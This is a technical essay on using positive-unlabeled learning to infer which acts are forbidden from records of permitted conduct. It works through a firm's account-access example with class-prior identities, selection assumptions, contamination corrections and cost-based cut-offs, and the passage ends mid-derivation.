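# Positive-unlabeled learning for inferring norm violations from compliant behavior

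## How a record of permitted acts can show what is forbidden

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes positive-unlabeled (PU) learning as training a two-class classifier from examples known to be positive and unlabeled examples that may belong to either class. The learner has no confirmed negatives. Medical records are a standard case. A patient's file lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but the patient may also have diseases that no doctor has found.

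Norms produce the same kind of data. A norm is a standard for which acts are permitted or forbidden in a given context. Most organizations have long records of people doing permitted things, such as approving a refund or resetting a password. Records of forbidden acts are scarce, and become scarcer as compliance improves. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, addressed this problem for software agents that join a society without knowing its rules. The popular method was to watch for sanctions and infer which norm had been broken. They wrote that learning this way is "difficult (if not impossible)" where agents mostly obey, and proposed learning from the obedient agents instead.

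An obedient act is weak evidence, though, because it directly refutes only the supposed rules that would have forbidden it. Current AI agents make poor use of even this evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed agents built on large language models in simulated communities, such as a café, for 200 steps of interaction. Each community had an arbitrary hidden norm and public penalties for breaking it. The agents' beliefs about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within distance six of anyone from another social group. It saw 173 such moves, none of them penalized, and kept the belief until it received a penalty itself. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test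 episodes on a familiar layout. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in inferring the norm.

Even a perfect reasoner could use those 173 moves alone only to rule out false prohibitions, not to confirm true ones, because "everything is permitted" fits any log of permitted acts, however long. The log becomes evidence of prohibition when it is compared with the acts that people might have performed. Oren and Meneguzzi use a planner to find these possible acts. Their program works out the goal behind each observed plan, generates the other plans that would have reached the same goal, and collects the states that the observed agents never pass through. If travelers from Aberdeen to Paris could all change planes in London and none of them ever does, a ban on going through London becomes a reasonable guess. PU learning makes a similar comparison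 using frequencies, treating a kind of act as suspect if it is common among the possible acts but scarce in the log.

### The log, the pool and the word "positive"

Suppose a firm wants to learn what its staff may do to customer accounts. Its labeled positives are the records in its *compliance log*, which covers conduct it takes to be permitted. It also has a *comparison pool* of 1,000 unlabeled candidate acts, some permitted and some forbidden. The *permitted share*, π, is the fraction of the pool that is actually permitted, which the PU literature calls the class prior. Here π = 0.8.

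| Kind of act | Pool | Random log | Actual log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, permitted | 600 | 750 | 980 |
| Rare, permitted (closing a dead customer's account) | 200 | 250 | 20 |
| Forbidden (disclosing another customer's address) | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The firm can see what kind of act each record describes, but it has no column marking which kinds are permitted. The random log shows what 1,000 records would look like, on average, if every permitted act were equally likely to be recorded. Routine acts outnumber rare ones three to one in this log because they do in the pool. The firm's actual log is selective and has hardly any of the rare acts.

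"Positive" here means permitted, whereas in the best-known uses of PU learning the positive class is wrongdoing. *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2020) notes that banks learn of some credit card fraud through customers' complaints, while other fraud remains undiscovered among the unlabeled users. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses audits of firms in the Greek energy market. Confirmed fraud is the labeled class, and an unlabeled firm may be honest, unaudited, or a cheat whom the auditors missed. In a compliance log, the label instead marks an act as permitted. The algebra is the same, but the positives among the unlabeled examples are now permitted acts that nobody recorded. Classifying a permitted act as forbidden is *wrongful prohibition*, and classifying a forbidden act as permitted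 is *wrongful permission*.

This orientation has precedents. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) uses labeled examples of normal cases to find abnormal ones in an unlabeled sample containing both. (Its π is the share of abnormal cases, which corresponds to 1 − π here.) *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) applies the same orientation to robots. An expert's demonstrations supply the permitted states, and a program trained to maximize reward supplies trajectories in which some states violate an unstated constraint.

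PU learning has two simpler alternatives. One-class learning uses only the log and flags whatever looks unlike it. The second method also uses the pool but treats every unlogged act as forbidden, which Bekker and Davis call the most naive assumption available. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, took 4,906 protein records at random from outside a specialized database, and a manual check found that 348 of them belonged in it. The second method would have wrongly treated those 348 records as negatives.

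### How acts get into the log

Everything now depends on how the log came to hold what it holds. Write y = 1 if an act is permitted and s = 1 if it reached the log. The *propensity* of an act with features x is the chance that it ends up in the log, given that it is permitted:

$$e(x) = \Pr(s = 1 \mid y = 1, x)$$

By assumption, forbidden acts never enter the log. The *label frequency*, c, is the average propensity over all permitted acts. Suppose 49% of the firm's 600 routine acts and 3% of its 200 rare permitted acts reached the log. Then c would be (600 × 0.49 + 200 × 0.03) / 800 = 0.375, and 98% of the logged acts would be routine, as in the firm's actual log.

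Elkan and Noto were the first to formally state the assumption behind most PU methods, *selected completely at random* (SCAR). Under SCAR, every permitted act is equally likely to be logged, so e(x) = c for all x. The log is then a fair sample of permitted conduct, though it may be very small because SCAR sets no minimum for c.

Logs of human conduct are often selective. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) proposed a weaker assumption for such cases in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. Under *selected at random* (SAR), an act's chance of being logged may depend on its recorded features but on nothing else. If closures of dead customers' accounts are logged less often than password resets, and the kind of act is recorded, SAR can hold while SCAR fails. Both assumptions fail if a supervisor logs acts according to how clearly acceptable they seemed, on grounds that no recorded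 field captures.

### Comparing shares

Of the 1,000 acts in the pool, 800 are permitted. A quarter of the random log consists of closures of dead customers' accounts, so about a quarter of the permitted acts, or 200, should be closures too. The pool has 200 closures, which matches that estimate, so closing such an account is permitted. The log contains no address disclosures, so none of the permitted acts should be disclosures, and the 200 disclosures in the pool must be forbidden.

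In symbols, let f(x) be the share of the pool made up of acts of type x, and let f₊(x) be the share of such acts among permitted acts only. The pool is a mixture of permitted and forbidden acts in the proportions π and 1 − π, so Bayes' rule gives the chance that an act of type x is permitted:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{\pi f_+(x)}{f(x)}$$

The firm can measure f(x), but it cannot measure f₊(x), because it has never seen the permitted acts as a whole. It has only seen the logged ones. Write f_log(x) for the share of acts of type x in the log. Bekker and Davis show, by a second use of Bayes' rule, that this share is a distorted copy of the one it needs:

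$$f_{\log}(x) = \frac{e(x)}{c}\, f_+(x)$$

Acts with above-average propensity take up too much of the log and acts with below-average propensity too little. Under SCAR e(x) equals c, the distortion vanishes, and the share of the log can stand in for the share of permitted acts:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x) = \pi \times \frac{f_{\log}(x)}{f(x)}$$

So the chance that an act is permitted is the permitted share, times the act's share of the log, divided by its share of the pool. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state the identity for the same arrangement of data as the firm's, and *DEDPUL* (2019) has it too. Note that c has dropped out. With a separate log and pool, the firm need not know how much permitted conduct goes unrecorded, so long as the omissions fall evenly. On the random log the three kinds of act come out like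 this:

- Routine acts: 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 1
- Closing a dead customer's account: 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.20 = 1
- Disclosing another customer's address: 0.8 × 0 / 0.20 = 0

It matters whether the log and the pool were collected separately. Sometimes both come from a single set of acts, because someone has marked some of the permitted ones and moved them to the log. The remaining pool then has a smaller share of permitted acts than the original set. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this share as (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ), where π is the permitted share of the original set and c is the fraction of its permitted acts that were moved. If the firm moved half of the 800 permitted acts out of its pool of 1,000 acts, the pool would keep 600 acts, 400 of them permitted, and the share would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Using 0.8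 for the depleted pool would overstate every act's chance of being permitted by a fifth.

In the example with three kinds of act, the log alone is enough to flag disclosures, because they never appear in it. The pool is needed when forbidden acts look ordinary. Suppose the firm's software files routine acts and address disclosures under one heading, "account viewed". That heading covers 75% of the random log, so a one-class method would treat it as the most normal kind of act. But it covers 80% of the pool, and the identity gives a permitted share of 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.75. The other quarter of the acts under the heading are forbidden, which matches the true count of 200 out of 800. The identity cannot show which 200 they are, because nothing on record distinguishes them, but it does show that the heading needs a closer look.

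Blanchard and colleagues make the general point that flagging whatever is rare among normal cases is the best policy only if abnormal cases are spread evenly over the region where normal ones occur, which there is seldom any reason to assume. Sorting cases by the ratio of their share of the pool to their share of the log does not require that assumption. When the distributions are known, it gives the same best test, at any fixed rate of false alarms, as directly comparing normal with abnormal cases would. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, cite a proof that some families of rules cannot be learned from any number of labeled positives without unlabeled examples like those in the pool.

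### Why an unlogged act proves nothing by itself

The firm's result depended on SCAR and a known π, but the data don't establish either. An act missing from the log may be forbidden, or it may be permitted but unlogged.

In the address disclosure example, the pool contains 200 disclosures and the random log contains none. The true explanation is that disclosure is forbidden, π is 0.8, and the log is a fair sample of the remaining acts. But the counts would be the same if disclosure were permitted, π were 1, and staff happened to record disclosures in a different system, so that disclosures had a propensity of zero while all other acts shared the same propensity. Even a million more records would not distinguish the two explanations. SCAR rules out the second, but only by assumption. Elkan and Noto conclude that no progress is possible without some assumption about which positives get labels.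 SAR alone does not remove the problem either. As Bekker and colleagues observe, if any act can have any propensity, a low propensity cannot be distinguished from a low chance of being permitted.

The same ambiguity affects permitted acts. Suppose the firm had kept only 50 records, chosen at random from its log. Closures of dead customers' accounts make up 2% of that log, so the chance that the sample would include none is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. Closures and disclosures would then look the same, with 200 of each in the pool and none in the 50 records. A rule that treated them alike would either stop staff from doing part of their job or let them hand out customers' addresses.

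Even under SCAR, the random log and the pool do not determine π. Any value up to 0.8 is consistent with the data, so estimating π requires further assumptions. At π = 0.4, for example, the identity gives 0.5 for routine acts, 0.5 for closures and 0 for disclosures, so half of the ordinary-looking acts would be forbidden for reasons that the recorded features do not show. The ranking of the three kinds of act is more reliable. Bourazas and colleagues prove the mirror-image result for fraud, showing that a constant rate of missed labels rescales the scores without changing their ranking.

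A ranking is enough to decide which acts to review first, but not to decide where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden acts. Mansouri and Ben-David show how not knowing π limits accuracy in the realistic case where no rule available to the learner classifies every act correctly. Even under SCAR, a learner that does not know π and makes no further assumptions cannot guarantee an error rate close to that of the best available rule. The lowest error rate it can guarantee is the best rule's rate multiplied by the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. For the firm's pool, that ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, so if the best rule misjudges 5% of acts, the guaranteed rate is about 20%.

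## Choosing the log and the pool to compare it with

The firm's example depends on three assumptions: each record describes one act, everything in the log really was permitted, and a suitable pool of 1,000 acts was available. Each is a choice, and a bad choice can spoil the result before training begins.

### What counts as one act

Suppose a household robot may enter a bathroom only when it is empty. Guo, Wang and colleagues use a similar example in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, where a privacy norm applies to a robot entering a bathroom but not a kitchen. Suppose also that the pool contains 1,000 possible room entries, with 600 into the kitchen, 300 into an empty bathroom and 100 into an occupied one. The permitted share is then 0.9, and bathroom entries make up 0.4 of the pool and a third of a random log.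 If the records give the room but not whether anyone was in it, the identity gives "enter the bathroom" a score of 0.9 × 0.333 / 0.4 = 0.75. A robot that takes any action scoring above one half will therefore enter the bathroom even when someone is inside.

If the two bathroom figures are swapped, so that 300 entries are into an occupied bathroom and 100 into an empty one, the score falls to 0.25 and the robot never cleans the bathroom. Without occupancy on record, permitted and forbidden entries look like the same act, and which error the robot makes depends on how often someone is in the room. With occupancy on record, entering an empty bathroom scores 1 and entering an occupied one scores 0 in both pools.

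The unit should therefore be an act together with the circumstances the norm depends on, and people's norms depend on many circumstances. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle asked 100 people to look at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a boardroom, and type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. Among the seven most frequent answers of each type for each of eight scenes, 95% of the things one is supposed to do and 84% of the things one is allowed to do came up for only one scene.

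Recording context makes the data sparse, though. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation make 1,024 possible contexts, so a log of 1,000 records averages less than one record per context even if it covers only a single kind of act. Guo and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a method that infers rewards from demonstrations by learning a separate reward function for each norm, plus a function that estimates from the context which norms are active. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of norms, instead of exponentially with the number of context variables. This helps only if there are few norms compared with contexts, and it assumes that the robot's actions don't change the context. A robot breaks that assumption if, for example, it knocks and someone comes out in response.

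Some norms need a still larger unit, the whole episode. If a clerk splits a big refund into five small ones, each below the limit that triggers a review, each refund would be fine alone, and only a record of the whole episode shows the violation. But episodes are fewer than acts, and hardly any two are alike. One forbidden act among fifty also makes the whole episode forbidden without showing which act was at fault. The best unit is probably the smallest one that includes everything the norm refers to, but choosing it requires some idea of the norm in advance.

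Even with a well-chosen unit, the log does not show whether people do something because they must. If everyone in the log knocks before entering, knocking may be obligatory, which would make entering without a knock forbidden, or it may be a habit. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a bar, where newcomers learn by watching that talking is "permissible, perhaps even obligatory". A pool that includes some people who skip the knock could help distinguish obligation from habit. If skipping it is permitted and the log is a fair sample, entries without a knock will appear in the log at the expected rate, but if it is forbidden, they will appear only in the pool.

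### What certifies a record as permitted

An act may be logged because someone with authority approved it, because nobody complained about it, or merely because it happened. Approval is the strongest evidence of compliance, but it also takes the most work, since somebody has to examine every act.

The absence of a complaint is much easier to collect, but it is much weaker evidence of compliance. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) trained classifiers to flag nearly every Reddit comment that might break one of eight widely shared norms, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. Crowd workers then checked a sample of the flagged comments. In the 97 most popular communities, about 4% of the comments left up in late 2020 were violations, and moderators had removed only about one violation in ten.

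The mere presence of a behavior in a log is even weaker evidence that it was compliant. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) examined four collections of recorded traffic of the kind developers use to train self-driving systems. Depending on the collection, between 0.8% and 6.3% of road users exceeded 14 meters per second, roughly the usual urban speed limit, and up to 1.8% crossed a solid line. These figures are rough because the speed threshold was the same on every road and one collection contained speeds near 100 meters per second, which are surely sensor errors.

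How much harm such records do depends on where they fall. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 records in the firm's random log are undetected violations. If they are spread evenly over all 200 forbidden acts in the pool, forbidden acts make up 3% of the log and 20% of the pool:

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.03}{0.20} = 0.12$$

A cut-off at one half still catches them. But suppose all 30 are of one type, say staff looking up their relatives' accounts, and that this type makes up only 30 of the 1,000 acts in the pool:

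$$0.8 \times \frac{0.03}{0.03} = 0.8$$

The classifier now permits looking up relatives. Nineteen such records would have been enough to push the score past one half.

The clustered case is the realistic one, because violations that nobody minds repeatedly go unpunished. Reddit's moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Park and colleagues found rates roughly equivalent to 48 violations per 1,000 comments, with moderators removing 5 of the 48. At those rates, violations make up 4.8% of what people posted and 4.3% of what remains. With a permitted share of 0.952, even the average violation would score about 0.86 and pass.

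Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, correct for contamination of this sort. If a fraction β of the log is truly permitted, their formula becomes, in the notation used here,

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\beta-\pi}\left(\frac{f_{\log}(x)}{f(x)} - \frac{1-\beta}{1-\pi}\right)$$

The subtraction assumes that the violations in the log are a fair sample of those in the pool, and removes the share they would then have. With β = 0.97, the score of the evenly spread violations drops from 0.12 to exactly 0, which is correct. The clustered violations stay at 0.8 because they are not a fair sample. The other 170 forbidden acts, which are missing from the log, get a score of −0.14. A probability can't be negative, so the firm can at least tell that the assumption is wrong.

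The formula divides by β − π, so it requires a log that is cleaner than the pool. A log that counts behavior as compliant just because it occurred may be no cleaner. If the log and the pool are both samples of ordinary traffic, each maneuver makes up the same share of both, and the original identity gives every maneuver the score π, which rates speeding and stopping at a red light as equally permitted.

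One could argue that a speed limit nobody keeps is not the real norm. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), which compared recorded traffic with formal traffic rules, also found frequent departures from the speed limit, and concluded that self-driving cars need knowledge of both the rules and how people behave. A log full of mild speeding is accurate if the norm is what drivers tolerate from one another, but contaminated if the norm is the posted limit. Whoever builds the classifier has to decide which norm it should learn, because they can't determine this from the records.

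### Where the pool comes from

The most direct pool is everything people did, before anyone screened it. Collecting it means recording violations too, which staff may resent. Most people comply most of the time, so π is usually high (about 0.95 for Reddit comments, judged by those eight norms). The great advantage of this pool is that habits cancel out, because they affect the log and the pool in the same way. But it can reveal only the prohibitions that somebody breaks. If no clerk has ever sold the customer list to a competitor, such a sale has a share of zero in both the log and the pool. The identity then divides zero by zero, and the classifier can only extrapolate from similar acts.

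A planner or a generative model can supply acts that nobody performs. Oren and Meneguzzi's planner did this for the travelers who never changed planes in London, and some later methods use a policy trained to seek reward. The work shifts from recording to modeling, because the program has to represent people's goals and what they could have done instead. π then depends on the program. If it generates ten forbidden shortcuts for every permitted route, π is 0.09, but nobody knows that figure in advance.

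This kind of pool can reveal prohibitions that everyone obeys, but it also produces false ones. Travelers may avoid London because it is expensive, even though no rule forbids going there. A planner that doesn't model manners will generate hundreds of examples of entering without knocking. None of them will match anything in the log, so the classifier will treat knocking as compulsory even if it is optional.

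The third option is to write a list of actions. Sarathy and colleagues did this in a follow-up experiment, where 360 people judged 14 actions per scene. Seven were actions earlier participants had often named for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. For permissions, π would be about one half by design, or somewhat more because some of the borrowed actions are acceptable in both scenes. Writing and checking a list takes people's time, and you can find only the prohibitions its author thought to include.

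The identity also requires permitted acts to occur in the same proportions in the pool as in the log, and on a list they don't. Suppose the firm lists each of its three kinds of act once, so that each kind makes up a third of the pool and π is 2/3. Routine acts are 75% of the random log, so the identity gives them a "probability" of 1.5. Closures of dead customers' accounts get 0.5. If the firm also counts each kind of act once in the log, the scores are correct: 1 for routine acts and closures, and 0 for address disclosures. But then a single undetected disclosure in the log counts as much as 750 routine acts, and raises the score for disclosures from 0 to 0.67.

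### The permitted share belongs to the pool

π describes the pool and changes with it, so it does not measure how strict a norm is. Suppose the firm's planner adds 600 address disclosures to the pool of 1,000 acts. The pool now has 800 permitted and 800 forbidden acts, and π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although neither the norm nor any clerk's behavior has changed.

The verdict on an ambiguous record can change all the same. Under the heading "account viewed", which covers both routine acts and disclosures, 600 of 800 acts were permitted before. Now it is 600 of 1,400, so the score drops from 0.75 to 0.43. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, study this situation, in which a classifier trained on a pool with share π has to work on one with share π′. They assume that permitted acts keep the same mix of features, and that forbidden acts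 do too. By Bayes' rule, the cut-off then moves from one half to

$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi')}{\pi(1-\pi')+(1-\pi)\pi'}$$

Their paper prints one minus this quantity, which is evidently an error, because it would make the cut-off stricter as permitted acts became more common. For a classifier trained on the enlarged pool and applied to the firm's real conduct, π is 0.5 and π′ is 0.8, so the cut-off should be 0.2. If the firm leaves it at 0.5, the classifier will label everything under "account viewed" as forbidden, although three quarters of those acts are permitted.

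The firm makes a subtler version of this mistake when it creates its log by moving records out of the pool, which lowers the pool's π. In experiments on images, Wang and colleagues found that methods designed for separately collected samples became much less accurate on data split this way. The firm can restore the original mix by putting copies of the records back in the pool.

### When the log and the pool come from different populations

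So far the pool has contained the same permitted acts as the log, in the same proportions, apart from the planner's proposals and the list. Often it doesn't. A firm might log conduct at its head office and take its pool from every branch, or fill out a thin pool with AI-generated cases. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, prove what remains learnable when the log is a random sample of permitted acts from the population of interest but the pool comes from somewhere else. Write D\*(S) for the share of that population's acts that fall in some set S, and D(S) for the share of the pool that does. They require that, for every set S,

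$$D^*(S) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\, D(S)^{1/q}$$

where σ is at most 1 and q is at least 1. In words, nothing that is common in the population may be too rare in the pool. A pool that is half genuine conduct and half junk qualifies, with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, whatever the junk is. A pool that lacks some kind of act that people in the population do perform does not qualify.

Under this condition, and if some rule in the family being considered classifies every act correctly, the learner can bring its error rate in the population below any chosen ε without knowing π. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of d/(εσ)^(2q) examples from the log and from the pool, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. Thinner coverage therefore requires more examples. With q = 2, acts that make up 10% of the population may be as little as 1% of the pool, but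 the number of examples grows with 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² when q = 1.

The usual approach of treating the pool as forbidden and minimizing errors can fail here, however much data there is. In an example adapted from Lee and colleagues, the log contains account look-ups spread evenly from 9:00 to 17:00, and the pool contains look-ups spread evenly from 5:00 to 21:00. Perhaps the staff work from 5:00 to 17:00 and may not look up accounts before 9:00. Or perhaps they work from 9:00 to 21:00 and may not look up accounts after 17:00. Both explanations produce exactly this log and are consistent with this pool. A learner limited to a single cut-off time can fit only one explanation, and if the other is true, it misclassifies a third of the staff's look-ups.

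Their algorithm avoids the choice. It finds the rule that permits nearly all of the log and as little of the pool as possible, discards the pool acts that rule forbids, and repeats the search on the rest. The final classifier permits only what all of these rules permit. Here the first round might produce "after 9:00" and the second "before 17:00". The combined rule, 9:00 to 17:00, is wrong only about hours when nobody works, so it classifies every actual look-up correctly in both stories. But if the early shift starts working evenings, the classifier will forbid evening look-ups that no norm prohibited.

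A firm that has several candidate pools and doesn't know which one covers its staff's conduct can merge them in equal parts. With q = 1, merging ten pools shrinks σ by at most a factor of ten, so the guarantee still holds, though it may require a hundred times as many examples.

Mansouri and Ben-David analyze the opposite mismatch, where the pool represents the right population and the log does not. Suppose again that some available rule makes no errors. If the log contains only kinds of permitted act that occur in the population, but in the wrong proportions, the learner mainly needs a larger log. Closures of dead customers' accounts are 25% of the firm's permitted acts but 2% of its log, a ratio of 0.08. By their bounds, the firm would need roughly twelve times as many log records as with a fair sample.

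Records of acts that never occur in the population cause more trouble. For example, head office may do permitted things that no branch ever does. A simple rule that is right about every branch may wrongly forbid those acts, and a learner that must permit everything in the log would then reject the rule. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that, without further assumptions, the number of examples needed in this case grows with the number of distinct possible acts, even for very simple families of rules. Their remedy is to assume that similar acts have the same status and to drop any log record that has nothing similar in the pool. The pool size this requires grows exponentially with the number of recorded features, so the remedy suits short records better than detailed ones. Where no available rule is perfect, their error bound includes a term for the distance between the logged acts and the population's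 permitted acts, which collecting more data does not reduce.

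## Training the classifier when the log is a random sample

The firm could compare shares by counting because its acts came in only three kinds. Real records have dozens of fields and hardly any two are alike, so most counts would be one or zero. A classifier avoids this problem by learning which features distinguish the log from the pool, and it can then score acts that were not in its training data. Most methods in this section assume SCAR, so the firm uses its random log. Most also need a value for π, which is 0.8 here.

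### Train log against pool, then rescale

The method that Elkan and Noto published in 2008 starts from a single set of acts, some of which have been logged. Suppose a supervisor goes through the firm's 1,000 acts and logs a random half of the 800 permitted ones, which leaves 600 acts unlogged. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario. The firm then takes three steps:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell logged acts from unlogged ones. The output, g(x), is the probability that an act with features x was logged.
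2. It works out c by dividing the logged fraction of all acts by π. Here that is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.
3. It divides g(x) by c.

This works because an act reaches the log only if it is permitted and somebody then logs it:

$$g(x) = \Pr(y=1 \mid x)\,\Pr(s=1 \mid y=1, x) = c\,\Pr(y=1 \mid x)$$

The second equality is the SCAR assumption. For example, the heading "account viewed" covers 600 permitted acts and 200 forbidden ones. The supervisor has logged 300 of these 800 acts, so g is 0.375, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.75, the correct share of permitted acts.

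Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a firm can skip the last two steps if it only needs a ranking, but not if it wants verdicts. No act should have a g above c, which is 0.5 here, so a firm that applied the usual cut-off of one half to g would permit nothing, not even routine acts. The right cut-off for g is c/2, or 0.25.

The division also requires g to be a calibrated probability. Elkan and Noto warn that logistic regression usually produces well-calibrated probabilities, but that decision trees, naive Bayes and support vector machines (SVMs, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin) do not. Scores from those methods need recalibrating first. Under SCAR, a g well above c can only come from estimation error.

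A variant keeps the unlogged acts in training but counts each one twice, once as permitted and once as forbidden, with weights that add up to 1. The weight on "permitted" is

$$\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

For account views it comes to 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, which matches the actual share of unlogged views that are permitted (300 of 500). On Elkan and Noto's protein records, dividing by c classified 95.0% correctly, the weighted variant 95.7%, and a classifier trained on the true labels 96.0%. The best earlier method reached 94.7% but required training 621 SVMs to find good settings, while the new methods required one or two.

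### When the log and the pool were collected separately

The firm's original data were different. It had a log of 1,000 records and a separate pool of 1,000 acts that nobody had thinned out. Bekker and Davis call this the case-control scenario. The firm can still train a classifier to tell log from pool, but g(x) now depends on how many records it happened to collect:

$$g(x) = \frac{n_{\log} f_{\log}(x)}{n_{\log} f_{\log}(x) + n_{\text{pool}} f(x)}$$

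Solving for the ratio of shares and multiplying by π gives the probability the firm wants:

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x) = \pi \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pool}}}{n_{\log}} \cdot \frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

So with separate data the firm should rescale the odds, g/(1 − g), instead of dividing g by c.

The wrong formula is easy to use because the software won't report an error. Suppose the firm merges its two files and treats them as a single training set. The merged file has 1,800 permitted acts, 1,000 of them from the log, so c is 0.556 and the cut-off c/2 is 0.278. An act with g = 0.278 has odds of 0.385, and its chance of being permitted within the pool is 0.8 × 0.385, or 31%. The correct cut-off for a 50% chance is g = 0.385.

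The classifier mislabels acts whose g falls between the two cut-offs. Suppose the heading "address given out" covers 100 acts in the pool. In 40 of them a clerk read customers their own address, which is permitted, and in 60 a clerk disclosed a customer's address to someone else, which is forbidden. The random log would have 50 records under this heading, so g is 50/150, or 0.333. With the merged-file cut-off, the classifier labels the heading permitted, although most of the acts under it are forbidden.

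Dividing by c is correct for the merged file, where 90 of the 150 records under the heading are permitted. But the merged file has a much larger share of permitted acts than the firm's real conduct does. The classifier therefore becomes more lax as the log grows. With 10,000 log records and the same pool, the cut-off c/2 would let through acts with only a 7% chance of being permitted.

Elkan and Noto point out that their own experiment used separately collected records. They tested on the same merged set, so their accuracy figures are right for that set. But in the unlabeled sample alone, only 348 of the 4,906 records belonged in the specialized database, and the cut-off c/2 would accept a record there with an 11% chance of belonging.

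### Setting the cut-off from the costs of the two errors

A cut-off of 50% makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. Let p be the chance that an act is permitted. Permitting it risks a wrongful permission with probability 1 − p, and forbidding it risks a wrongful prohibition with probability p. The expected cost of permitting is lower when

$$p > \alpha = \frac{\text{cost of wrongful permission}}{\text{cost of wrongful permission} + \text{cost of wrongful prohibition}}$$

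If disclosing an address is nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate act, α is 0.9 and the firm should allow only acts that are at least 90% likely to be legitimate. "Account viewed", at 0.75, then becomes forbidden. Blocking all 800 views does 600 units of harm, one for each legitimate view, while allowing them does 200 × 9 = 1,800. Allowing them would do less harm only if a disclosure were less than three times as bad as a blocked legitimate view.

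*Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) derives this rule for PU learning and proves that a change in the permitted share is equivalent to a change in costs, so a single cut-off can account for both. When the firm trained on the pool its planner had filled with extra disclosures, the cut-off for its real conduct fell to 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If wrongful permission is also nine times as bad, the odds become 9 to 4 and the cut-off rises to 0.69.

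For the firm's separate files, the cut-off on the raw score is

$$g^* = \frac{\alpha\, n_{\log}}{\alpha\, n_{\log} + \pi\, n_{\text{pool}}}$$

With α = 0.9 this is 0.529. An act that is certainly permitted has a g of 0.556, so the range from "90% likely" to "certain" spans less than 0.03 on the raw scale, and small errors in g change verdicts. For example, a permitted kind of act that makes up 1% of the pool supplies 10 pool acts and 12.5 log records on average. If the counts happen to be 11 and 12 instead, its score is 0.8 × 12/11 = 0.87, which is below the 0.9 cut-off, and the classifier forbids it. High cut-offs are therefore most likely to forbid permitted acts that are rare, because their counts are small.

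A high α also makes an accurate π more important. If the firm uses an estimate π̂ in place of π, the rule permits acts whose true chance of being compliant exceeds απ/π̂. Suppose the true π is 0.8. With α at 0.5, an estimate of 0.7 moves the cut-off from 50% to 57%, and an estimate of 0.9 moves it to 44%. Both errors are tolerable. With α at 0.9, an estimate of 0.7 pushes the cut-off above 100%, so the classifier forbids everything.

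Keeping the probabilities lets the firm change its mind about costs without retraining. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama recommend estimating the log's share divided by the pool's share, as in the identity, rather than the inverse. The first ratio cannot exceed 1/π, which is 1.25 for the firm, while the inverse has no upper limit and becomes very large for acts the log hardly contains. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, with 500 labeled positives and 2,000 unlabeled examples, the bounded ratio gave 83.6% accuracy and its inverse 71.8%.

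### Estimating the error rate without forbidden examples

Another family of methods looks directly for the classifier with the fewest errors, without estimating the probabilities. They need no examples of forbidden acts, because they can calculate the classifier's errors on those acts by subtraction.

Write ℓ₊(x) for the penalty the classifier's score on x would earn if x were really permitted, and ℓ₋(x) for the penalty if x were really forbidden. In the simplest case each penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The average penalty over the pool, known as the risk, is

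$$R = \pi\, E_{\text{permitted}}[\ell_+] + (1-\pi)\, E_{\text{forbidden}}[\ell_-]$$

where E stands for an average over the acts named. The firm has no sample of forbidden acts, so it cannot compute the last average. But the pool is made up of permitted and forbidden acts, which means that

$$E_{\text{pool}}[\ell_-] = \pi\, E_{\text{permitted}}[\ell_-] + (1-\pi)\, E_{\text{forbidden}}[\ell_-]$$

Under SCAR, averages over the log can stand in for averages over all permitted acts. Substituting gives the *unbiased risk estimator*:

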